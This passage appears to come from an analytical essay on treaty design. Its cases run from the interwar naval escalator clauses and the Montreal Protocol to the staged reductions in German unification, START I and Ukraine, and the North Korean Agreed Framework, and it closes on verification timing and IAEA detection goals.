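The 1930 limits were due to apply on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired, and by then each navy had to scrap its surplus ships. Britain wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000. It first hoped to negotiate this, but in June the U.S. State Department said it preferred Britain to invoke Article 21, and reserved the right for the United States to keep a proportionate surplus. Britain invoked the clause in July.

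Japan's destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate share of the increase was about 28,000 tons. Japan replied that it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines above the limits, according to *Old Naval Vessels*, a press report from the time on Papers Past. The total was within Japan's share, but Article 21 did not let Japan add submarines in response because Britain had not named them. Washington suggested that Japan invoke the clause independently.

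In December Japan said it was prepared to do so. Turner and Dooman of the State Department recorded that Japan cited the needs of national defence "in the present international situation". It did not mention new ships built by an outside power, the grounds Article 21 required. The Americans accepted this anyway and told the Japanese embassy that Japan was the "sole judge" of its own security needs, provided it used Article 21.

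The condition had become a formality, but the procedure still had some value because all three governments stayed within the treaty and knew which ships the others were keeping. The stakes were also low, since the ships were old and the treaty had only weeks to run. Bingham, the ambassador in London, had reported in September that the British did not find the extra submarines very alarming.

### A gun limit that changed by itself

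Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, and it walked out of the next London conference in January 1936. That March the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan. It kept limits on the size and guns of individual ships but dropped those on total tonnage. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, told the Senate that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to renew the tonnage limits, according to the transcript on ibiblio.

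Article 4 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) reduced the largest permitted battleship gun from 16 inches to 14. But the limit would return to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the smaller gun before the new treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. In January 1937 Japan told Britain that it opposed limits on types of ship without limits on numbers, Hull (1937) reported. On 27 March it formally declined the 14-inch limit, according to Hansard (1937), the record of debates in the British Parliament. Although Japan was outside the new treaty, its refusal returned the limit to 16 inches without a vote or a notice from any of the parties.

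The automatic rule prevented an argument about what should happen if Japan refused, but it did not give every country time to act on the outcome. Britain laid down the first two battleships of its *King George V* class on 1 January 1937, three months before the deadline, and armed them with 14-inch guns. The Americans had designed their next class to take either size. A U.S. State Department message shows that President Roosevelt tried once more to persuade the other naval powers to keep to 14 inches, although the treaty no longer required it, before the Americans chose 16 inches that summer.

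### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

The 1936 treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships, but its escalator clause was stricter than the 1930 treaty's. Article 25 applied when an outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits on size or guns. A party that wanted to respond had to state exactly how far it would depart from the limits. The parties then had three months to agree on the smallest possible departures. After that, each was free to act, subject to anything they had agreed.

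By February 1938, members of Parliament were asking about reports of Japanese battleships of 43,000 tons, according to Hansard (1938). Japan refused to disclose its plans. It argued that exchanging information would not contribute to fair disarmament without limits on total numbers, according to a State Department release quoted on ibiblio. *Navy Strength*, a press report on Papers Past, gives a more practical reason, that a country with a weaker navy needs secrecy.

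The treaty powers therefore could not prove that the trigger had been met. The American secretary of state, Hull (1938), admitted in a telegram of 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He thought Article 26 was legally safer because it required only a change of circumstances. But the article let a party depart only from its announced building programme for the year, and did not mention the limits on size. The United States eventually agreed to use Article 25. Hull proposed saying in the joint notification that Japan's silence left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports. This treated a refusal to answer as evidence, which a better clause could have done openly by making refusal a trigger.

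The three-month consultation changed the result. In March Hull wanted no limit on size or guns. Kennedy, the new American ambassador, reported that British officials argued at a meeting in April that even a high limit would be better than none. The French also wanted a limit, as close to the old one as possible. They feared that without one the European navies would start building larger ships, and that the competition might spread to smaller classes. On 30 June the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. According to Hansard, the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure on which they could agree. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, and signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day. Italy accepted the new limit in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying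 the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

The reports about Japan were correct except that their figures were too low. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The new 45,000-ton limit was far below the size of the ship that had prompted it. It also came too late by the warning-time formula, because battleships take years to build. *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and the first American battleship designed to the new limit followed in early 1943.

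The escalator clauses let Britain and the United States respond without breaking or abandoning the treaty. The states that remained kept a common ceiling and continued to notify each other of new ships. But the clauses could not make Japan disclose its plans or give it a reason to return. In 1930 the right to a proportionate increase had preserved the ratio between the fleets, which Japan wanted to change most.

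In testimony available on ibiblio, Davis had told the Senate that other states had rejected the Washington treaty because it was too rigid, and that a more flexible one might last longer. The more flexible treaty did not last longer. Its limits took effect in July 1937, and Britain suspended its obligations when war began in September 1939. The war makes this a poor test of flexibility, though Japan's main complaint seems to have been about its share.

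### Short terms and planned renegotiation

Both London treaties had an end date and provided for talks on a successor, in 1935 for the first and 1941 for the second. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models when states should choose a limited term with renegotiation. In her model, states know that an agreement will benefit them but not how it will divide the gains. They learn this from experience, and can then take on the burden of new talks to restore the balance. The greater the uncertainty about the division, the more they gain from a limited term. They gain less if results also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which Koremenos calls noise, because they then find it harder to tell how the agreement is working.

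A simplified version with two states shows both effects. Suppose they sign an agreement that should give each 50 a year, but it turns out to give one of them 70 and the other 30, and neither knows in advance which. With square-root utility, each would accept a guaranteed 47.9 a year instead, about 2.1 less than the equal split. If new talks would restore the equal split for ten years, they are worth about 21 to each state before it knows its position. If the likely imbalance is only 60 to 40, they are worth about 5. States that expect the talks to cost them 10 each would therefore plan to renegotiate in the first case but not in the second.

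If noise makes A's yearly result vary around its true average with a standard deviation of 30, there is a 25 per cent chance that the wrong state appears to be the winner after one year. After nine years the chance is only about 2 per cent, but the loser has had to put up with the imbalance all that time.

Koremenos applies the model to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, such as Italy and West Germany, wanted a limited term because they did not know how much the treaty would hold back their civil nuclear industries. The negotiators settled on 25 years, followed by a conference to decide how long to extend it. In 1995, after 25 years' experience, the parties extended it indefinitely. This fits the model well, but it is a weak test because it is a single case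 chosen to illustrate the theory.

Her *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) provides broader evidence from a random sample of roughly 150 agreements in the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Agreements made under greater uncertainty were more likely to have a limited duration, as the theory predicts. This supports the claim that states choose the length of their agreements deliberately. It doesn't show that limited terms made those agreements possible, because the sample contains no failed negotiations. Uncertainty is also hard to measure from outside, so the result depends on how well the study measured it.

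The model explains less about Japan. Japan could see from the start how the ratio divided the gains, because the figures were in the treaty. By the 1930s its government wanted an equal fleet and was more willing to do without an agreement. The 1930 limits would lapse if the talks failed, so Japan could end them by waiting. A fixed term is safer when the parties are likely to find a problem they all want to fix than when one of them is likely to want a different bargain.

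### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. Scientists had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica two years earlier but had not yet established its cause. The negotiators agreed on moderate cuts and a way to change them. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, and within four years its parties had replaced a 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out.

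| Decided in | CFC limits for industrial countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from July 1989, 20% cut from July 1993, 50% cut from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% cut from 1997, phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, phase-out by 1996 |

The original protocol also froze halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The parties later agreed to phase them out by 2000, then moved the deadline up to 1994. All these phase-outs allowed exemptions for uses the parties considered essential.

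Under Article 6, the parties must review the limits at least every four years, beginning in 1990, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Before each review, panels of experts, who do not set the limits themselves, report to the parties on the damage to the ozone layer and the available substitutes. The parties can then learn whether a stricter limit is needed and whether industry could meet it.

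Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets the parties tighten the schedule for a chemical that the protocol already covers. A party must circulate its proposal at least six months before the meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. In 1990 the parties replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing and industrial countries. The decision, called an adjustment, binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notification and without ratification. A party can avoid an adjustment only by leaving the treaty.

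Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The adjustments agreed in London in June 1990 took effect in March 1991, but the amendment agreed at the same meeting, which added the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, did not take effect until August 1992. Later amendments added two families of CFC substitutes, HCFCs in 1992 and HFCs in 2016. HFCs barely harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States did not ratify the HFC amendment until 2022, three years after it entered into force.

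An adjustment therefore works well when the parties learn more about a known danger, but it does not help with a chemical that nobody has listed. States may be willing to accept majority decisions partly because the restriction to listed chemicals lets them know from the start which industries a vote can affect.

The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay the cuts by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. China and India did not sign in 1987, and growth in their use of refrigerators could have cancelled out much of the benefit of the cuts. In London in 1990, the industrial countries agreed to create a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

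The London amendment stated explicitly, in Article 5(5), that developing countries' ability to carry out the controls "will depend upon" effective financial cooperation and the transfer of technology. A country that could not comply because it had not received this help could notify the secretariat, and the parties would decide what to do at their next meeting. In the meantime, nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it. Under the naval clause of 1930, by contrast, a state could make its own finding and act on it. Developing countries had to phase out CFCs by 2010.

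### Why ozone limits fell and battleship limits rose

Countries could keep tightening the limits on CFCs partly because CFCs had substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and chemical companies could expect to sell the replacements. Each tightening made the market for substitutes more certain, which encouraged more investment in them and made the next tightening cheaper. A navy that expected to face a 60,000-ton battleship had no similar reason to accept a smaller one of its own.

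Outsiders also affected the two treaties differently. If a country outside the Montreal Protocol released CFCs, it harmed everyone, but it did not give the parties a military reason to release more. From 1990, the parties also banned imports of the controlled chemicals from outsiders. But when Japan built a larger battleship, Britain and the United States became less safe if they kept to the old limit. A vote like those held under the Protocol could not have solved this, because it would not have bound Japan.

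CFC emissions were much easier to observe than Japan's battleship construction. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, where a few stations can measure them without permission from the countries that release them. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years despite the phase-out, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Japan, by contrast, built its battleships in guarded yards, and in Nagasaki the builders hid *Yamato*'s sister ship behind a huge curtain of sisal rope.

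These advantages would probably have helped almost any ozone treaty, so the success of the Montreal Protocol does not prove that its adjustment procedure would work elsewhere. But negotiators created two of them, the trade restrictions and the fund, which gave reluctant countries a reason to join. Japan, by contrast, would stay in the naval system only if it was allowed a fleet as large as the British or American one, and neither country would accept that.

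## Staged reductions: German unification and other sequences

In a staged reduction, the parties agree on the whole series of steps at the start, and each step depends on a date, an event or the other side's previous step. The parties to the Montreal Protocol instead decided on each new cut as they learned more. The German settlement of 1990 was a staged reduction, and its main reductions were carried out even though the Soviet Union, which had signed it, dissolved partway through.

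### Small steps and the last step

Suppose states A and B each have 100 missiles. Destroying a missile leaves its owner worse off by 1 and the other side better off by 2, so each gains 100 if both destroy everything. If they agree to destroy them all on one day, A can keep its missiles while B destroys its own, so that A gains 200 and B loses 100. They could instead destroy ten at a time and stop as soon as either fails to do its part.

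| Step at which A cheats | A's total gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 9 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 |
| Never | 100 |

If A cheats early, it now loses most of what it could have gained, and B loses only 10 on the step at which A cheats. But no step follows the tenth, so A does better by cheating there. If B expects this, it won't carry out the tenth step either. The ninth then becomes the last step, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier step, back to the first. Real governments may not reason that far ahead, and B risks little by trying one step to see what A does. A reward for finishing also helps. If A receives 15 once it has destroyed its last missile, it ends up with 115 by finishing and 110 by cheating. But A then has to trust whoever promised the reward.

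Disarmament is also difficult because a state may be unable to rebuild complex weapons once it has destroyed them. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model two players who can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. This prevents backsliding, but it also removes a punishment, because if one player cheats, the other can only refuse to give more and can't take back what it has already given. The players therefore can't move to full cooperation at once, since they would have nothing left to withhold. Lockwood and Thomas write that the economist Thomas Schelling was perhaps the first to make this point, in 1960.

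In their model, the steps continue forever and keep getting smaller. Suppose that the costs and benefits of destroying each missile recur every year, and that both states have a discount factor of 0.8. By their formula, the fastest schedule that neither side would want to break starts with a cut of 37.5 missiles, and each later cut is 62.5 per cent of the one before.

| Year | Missiles each side has destroyed, of 100 |
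|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 60.9 |
| 3 | 75.6 |
| 5 | 90.5 |
| 10 | 99.1 |

If the two states were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5 or less, they would destroy no missiles. Even the patient states face the problem of the last step again after ten years, when each has less than one missile left, because they cannot destroy part of a missile.

Cooperation can also stop well short of the goal. In another of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, full cooperation is 1, and each further unit of cooperation requires a larger sacrifice than the last. With the same discount factor of 0.8, the players begin at 0.4 and approach 0.8 but never pass it. Close to full cooperation, another step adds little to their joint gain, while a player who skips it still avoids a large sacrifice. The model suggests making large cuts early and small ones late, and gives a reason why a low ceiling may be easier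 to keep than a complete ban. It assumes that each side immediately sees what the other has done.

### The terms of 1990

The Soviet Union had strong leverage in 1990 because a final settlement needed its consent as one of the four wartime Allies, and because it had a large army in East Germany. West Germany wanted unification, full sovereignty and continued membership of NATO. Chancellor Helmut Kohl and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reached the main bargain in the Caucasus on 15 and 16 July. The Roanoke Times reported that Gorbachev told reporters a united Germany would one day be in NATO if it chose to be, whether Moscow liked it or not.

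*Results of the Kohl-Gorbachev Talks* (Kohl, 1990) lists ten points. Soviet troops would leave within three to four years, which Kohl took to mean by 1994 at the latest. Until then NATO would not extend its structures into eastern Germany, although its mutual defence guarantee would cover the whole country from the day of unification. Germany would renounce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. At the Vienna talks on conventional forces, it would also promise to cut its forces to 370,000 troops, a promise it made six weeks later.

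One reason for Bonn to make the troop promise in Vienna was that a limit imposed by the wartime victors on Germany alone would have recalled the Treaty of Versailles, which held the German army to 100,000 men after the First World War. In the declaration of 30 August, the government could present the cut as its contribution to talks about everyone's forces. Tying the cut to the CFE treaty also gave Moscow a reason to ratify the treaty, because the cut was not due to begin until Moscow did so. Moscow needed some encouragement, since the Soviet Union and Germany had to scrap most of the weapons, as the historian Tim Geiger notes.

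The last major obstacle was money. Two days before the signing, West Germany agreed to pay more than $7 billion towards the Soviet withdrawal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Pledges $7 Billion for Soviet Pullout* (1990). CVCE's *The Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* puts the terms at 12 billion Deutschmarks and an interest-free loan of another 3 billion. The largest part was for housing in the Soviet Union for returning soldiers, many of whom had no homes.

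### Which duty waited for which event

The settlement used several triggers, and one side's step did not always wait for the other's.

| Event | What it started or ended |
|---|---|
| Unification, 3 October 1990 | German territorial defence units could enter eastern Germany, but not units assigned to NATO |
| The settlement treaty enters into force, 15 March 1991 | The borders became final and the four Allies' rights ended |
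| The CFE treaty enters into force, 9 November 1992 | Germany's cut to 370,000 was due to begin |
| The last Soviet or Russian troops leave, due by the end of 1994 | German units assigned to NATO could enter eastern Germany, and the permanent ban on foreign forces and nuclear weapons there began |

The Soviet withdrawal had a deadline but no trigger. Article 4 of the treaty says that the withdrawal would take place "in connection with the implementation of" the German troop cut. The dates do not fit the possible reading that each depended on the other, because on the plain words Moscow had to finish before Bonn did.

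The treaty prevented the Western powers from exploiting the Soviet withdrawal by building up their forces in Berlin while it was under way. American, British and French troops could stay in the city as long as Soviet forces were in eastern Germany, if Germany asked them to. Article 5 of the *Two-Plus-Four Treaty on Germany* (German History in Documents and Images, 1990) barred foreign forces in Berlin from exceeding their numbers or equipment on the day of signature and from bringing in new categories of weapons.

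Each side also had leverage over the other during the withdrawal. Germany spread its payments over four years, so it could have stopped paying if the Soviet withdrawal had stalled. The Soviet Union could have responded to missed payments by leaving its remaining troops in place, which would have kept NATO's German units out of the east. Once the withdrawal was complete, Moscow had no troops in Germany to use as leverage if Bonn broke its promises.

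### How the two sides carried it out

On 1 October 1990, the Soviet Union had 363,700 military personnel in 17 divisions in East Germany, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The European Context*. DW's *Remembering Russia's Retreat* (2004) gives a slightly lower figure of about 340,000 troops, plus 207,000 civilian staff and family members who also had to move. The last soldiers left on 31 August 1994, four months before the deadline. A few hundred of them marched out of Berlin in a ceremony that President Boris Yeltsin and Chancellor Helmut Kohl attended, according to The Moscow Times' *Russians to Make Last March of WWII*. The Western garrison left Berlin eight days later.

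The size of the German cut depends on the starting figure. Kohl said that the ceiling of 370,000 was 45 per cent below the combined authorised strength of the two German armies, which implies a starting figure of about 673,000. Press reports in July put their combined strength at about 600,000, which makes the cut 38 per cent. Geiger counts about 450,000 West German soldiers and the 100,000 who were still in the East German army, which makes it about a third. The treaty did not need to specify a starting figure because it set a ceiling rather than a percentage reduction.

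Germany reduced its forces to 370,000 by the end of 1994, at least ten months before the declaration's three-to-four-year period could end. The German government's *Germany. White Paper 1994* (1994) treated that date as the deadline, and a Bundestag report confirms that the forces met it. In July 1994 the government decided to reduce them further, to 340,000, partly to save money.

Germany would probably have cut its forces even without the settlement. Its defence budget fell from 53.6 billion Deutschmarks in 1991 to 49.85 billion in 1993, and the number of 19-year-old men who registered for conscription dropped from 470,000 in 1990 to 377,000 in 1992. Russia could hardly afford to keep an army in Germany. The settlement therefore shows that two willing governments can follow a staged plan, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would have completed the stages if one of them had wanted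 to stop.

### When the Soviet Union dissolved

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, when the withdrawal still had more than two and a half years to run. Russia declared that it would continue the Soviet Union's treaties, and it took over the army in Germany along with the duty to remove it. In December 1992 the German and Russian governments changed the original deal through a new exchange, in which Yeltsin agreed to bring the withdrawal date forward to the end of August 1994 and Kohl promised another 550 million Deutschmarks for housing. When the army left, *Statement on Withdrawal of Russian Forces From Eastern Europe* (Clinton 1994) described the departure as fulfilling agreements between Germany and the Soviet Union.

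The dissolution of the Soviet Union complicated the trigger for the German cut. Twenty-two states had signed the CFE treaty in November 1990, but eight Soviet successor states had territory in the area it covered. They divided the Soviet weapons quota among themselves in Tashkent in May 1992, and each then had to ratify the treaty. Any one of them could have kept it from entering into force, and Germany's duty to reduce its forces would then not have begun. Germany was already making reductions, so the trigger made little practical difference, but a more reluctant government could have used the unmet condition as an excuse to wait.

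### The dispute over NATO enlargement

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, and more countries followed from 2004. Russian leaders have said that this broke a promise made in 1990. The settlement treaty contains no such promise. Its restrictions apply only to eastern Germany, and Article 6 protects Germany's right to belong to alliances.

The dispute is about what Western leaders said before they wrote the treaty. On 9 February 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker used the phrase "not one inch eastward" three times in a meeting with Gorbachev, according to a National Security Archive briefing in NukeWatch's *NATO Expansion*. He also agreed with Gorbachev that NATO expansion was unacceptable. The formula came from West German Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher.

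Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War, called the promise not to enlarge NATO a myth in a 2009 article. He argued that the talks concerned only East Germany, and that nobody gave Moscow an assurance about Poland or any other member of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, which still existed. Gorbachev partly supported this view in a 2014 interview, saying the participants had not discussed NATO's expansion at all, although he also thought enlargement violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

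The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson argued in 2016 that American officials repeatedly indicated to the Soviet Union that NATO would not move east, while privately keeping that option open. Because diplomats often rely on spoken assurances, he argued, the absence of a written one does not settle the matter. The West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, was thinking beyond East Germany when he told the British foreign secretary in February 1990 that Moscow needed some assurance that Poland would not leave the Warsaw Pact one day and join NATO the next. But his remark to another Western minister doesn't prove that Soviet leaders received such an assurance.

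In *Not One Inch* (2021), the historian Mary Elise Sarotte finds some truth in both accounts. Baker did make the offer, but the White House soon moved away from it, and Gorbachev never got it in writing. He then accepted a treaty that let NATO extend across the old dividing line, in return for money and the limits on eastern Germany.

Kramer is right about what the treaty requires, but Shifrinson has the better case about what Soviet leaders could reasonably have expected, at least for the early months of 1990. Neither account shows that Moscow could have obtained a written condition, since the United States might have refused. By the time enlargement became a practical question, the Soviet Union had given its consent and Russia had removed its troops, so Moscow had little left to withhold.

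### What became of the CFE treaty

The CFE treaty later led to a similar dispute, with the roles reversed. Its limits applied to two groups of states, one of which no longer existed, so the parties signed an adapted version with national limits in Istanbul in November 1999. At the same summit, Russia promised to remove forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO's members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until it had done so. Russia answered that these promises were separate from the treaty, whose text did not make ratification depend on them. Russia ratified the adapted treaty in 2004 but left some troops in both countries, and the treaty never entered into force.

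The original treaty had worked well in its first years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Germany's holdings of tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters fell from 22,300 to 8,599 between July 1992 and November 1995. The Federation cautions that countries cut more than the treaty required, for their own economic and strategic reasons. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. NATO's members, including Germany, then suspended the treaty.

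The 1990 declaration that limited Germany's armed forces to 370,000 personnel had no provision for what should happen if the CFE treaty ended. Under the declaration's literal wording, the limit still binds Germany, because the condition that triggered it has already been met and no clause ends it. A government that wanted to be free of the limit could argue that circumstances had changed fundamentally, but international law sets a high bar for that argument.

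The parliament's research service examined the effect of the suspension and the meaning of "personnel strength" (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2024). The second question may matter more. Germany's 2025 plans aim for about 260,000 active soldiers and 200,000 reservists by the mid-2030s. Together they would exceed the ceiling, but the active soldiers alone would be well below it. Germany's 1994 White Paper applied the ceiling to active personnel and foresaw a wartime strength of 650,000 to 700,000. This supports excluding reservists, though it was only Germany's interpretation.

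### START I and Ukraine

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991. It required each side to reduce its arsenal in three stages to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules.

| Years after entry into force | Missiles and bombers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| 7 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

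Five months after START was signed, the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear weapons were in four countries. Ukraine had about 1,900 of the warheads, although Moscow kept the launch codes. In a protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined START and promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. The Russian parliament approved START that November on the condition that Russia would not exchange the ratification documents, which would bring the treaty into force, until all three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

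Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994, but Ukraine held out. In November 1993 its parliament approved START but rejected the promise to give up all the nuclear weapons on its territory, and it asked for security guarantees and compensation. Russia had refused to bring START into force until all three countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This condition put pressure on Ukraine, because the United States now wanted the same thing as Russia, but it also gave Ukraine the bargaining power to hold up a treaty between the two largest nuclear powers.

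The three presidents broke the deadlock in January 1994 with a smaller exchange. Within ten months Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would send fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. Each country could see the other's deliveries before giving up everything. On 5 December 1994, at a summit in Budapest, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START I entered into force. The United States and Russia completed the last stage of the START I reductions on time, in December 2001.

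In Budapest, Russia, Britain and the United States also signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Britain and the United States did not promise to defend Ukraine. The last warheads left for Russia in June 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine could not respond by taking back the warheads, as in the model of irreversible steps.

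Ukraine gave up the warheads in return for a promise with no completion date, and it had nothing left to secure that promise. This doesn't mean it should have kept the weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should, because only a nuclear deterrent would protect it from Russia. But Mariana Budjeryn stresses in *Inheriting the Bomb* that Ukraine had no usable deterrent and would have had to build one at great cost, probably in isolation from the West.

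### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva in October 1994. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium and was building two larger ones. It agreed to give up all three in stages, in return for two modern reactors that are harder to use for making bombs.

| Stage | North Korea | The United States and its partners |
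|---|---|---|
| At the start | Stops the old reactors and the plutonium plant, with inspectors present | Begin oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
| When a "significant portion" of the reactor project is complete | Lets inspectors establish how much plutonium it had already made | Deliver the key nuclear components |
| When both new reactors are complete | Finishes dismantling the old ones | |

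The first stage largely worked. The Yongbyon reactor stayed shut down for eight years, and inspectors monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. But the new reactors, due in 2003, fell far behind schedule, and workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Oil shipments often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for them. The two governments also disagreed about when inspectors should begin investigating North Korea's past nuclear activities. The United States wanted them to start early because the work would take years, while North Korea pointed out that the agreement did not require it until a later stage.

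In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly seeking to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. They said North Korea admitted this, but it later denied having done so. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted the reactor, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

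Critics of the agreement conclude that North Korea never meant to disarm and took the oil while it worked on another route to a bomb. Defenders, such as the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, reply that enrichment was still years from producing a bomb, and that ending the agreement let North Korea use the plutonium it had been unable to use under the freeze. Both can be right about the facts, since the secret programme broke North Korea's promises and the American response ended the part of the deal that was working.

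### What differed between the three sequences

| | Soviet withdrawal | Ukraine's warheads | Agreed Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned or actual length | About four years | About two and a half years from the January 1994 deal | At least nine years |
| Payment along the way | Money and housing | Reactor fuel | Oil |
| Could the disarming state easily go back? | No | No | Yes, within weeks |
| Value of what it gave up, to that state | Low and falling | Uncertain | High |

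Soldiers left Germany and warheads left Ukraine from the first stage on. North Korea only shut down its nuclear plant at first, and it and the United States left their most important concessions for later. The United States would not deliver the key reactor parts until it knew about North Korea's past nuclear activities, and North Korea would not reveal them until the reactors were well advanced. Small oil deliveries could not make up for leaving so much to the final exchange.

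The long schedule also exposed the Agreed Framework to political change. Republicans, many of whom opposed the deal, won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and a president more hostile to it took office in 2001. In Germany, Kohl remained chancellor throughout the Soviet withdrawal. The steps there were also easier to see, because an army can't hide whether it has left, while centrifuges can be hidden in an ordinary building.

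Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The simplest explanation is that Russia wanted to leave Germany and North Korea wanted to keep the option of a bomb. If so, a better sequence might only have delayed the outcome, but it could still have made a breach harder. If North Korea had shipped out its fuel rods in the first stage, in return for a larger early payment, it could not have gone back to that plutonium in 2003. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this order more closely, since Iran had to ship out most of its enriched uranium before the main sanctions ended.

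## Verifying that a condition has been met

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained two kinds of condition. Iran had to stay within limits, including a cap of 300 kilograms on its stock of low-enriched uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could verify the cap by weighing the uranium at known plants. Further relief from sanctions was due in October 2023, or earlier if the agency concluded that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities. To reach that conclusion, the agency had to be confident that Iran was not hiding nuclear material or plants anywhere in the country.

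### Obeying a limit and meeting a trigger

Checking that a party obeys its current limit is different from checking that the event that changes the limit has occurred. Limits usually apply to things a party has declared, such as ships, missiles or uranium, while the event may involve something undeclared, a newly gained capability or the actions of an outsider. In 1938 the naval powers could exchange figures for their own battleships, but their escalator clause depended on the size of a ship in a guarded Japanese yard.

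The IAEA draws a similar distinction between correct declarations, which contain no false figures, and complete ones, which leave nothing out. In 1993, after inspectors found a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, the agency began to develop better ways to check completeness. States can now sign an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both this protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard inspection agreement. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. It had found no sign of cheating in these states but was still assessing whether they had undeclared material or activities.

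### Detecting a breach in time

The timing rule for detecting a breach is

detection time + response time < breakout time

where breakout time is the time a violator needs to turn permitted capacity into the forbidden capability. Suppose it is 90 days. If inspectors visit every 30 days, take 15 days to analyse their samples, and governments need 60 days to respond, the total can reach 105 days. A violator that starts just after a visit will finish first. With a visit every 10 days, the total is at most 85 days. The parties can also lengthen the breakout time by reducing stocks or equipment. American officials estimated that the 2015 deal raised the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

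The IAEA has quantified part of this rule. Its standard agreement calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material but defines neither term. An expert advisory group proposed figures in 1977, and the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Conversion time is the time needed to turn the material into metal bomb components. The table combines figures from the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the detection goals that Cochran quotes from an earlier edition.

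| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused fuel or chemical compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

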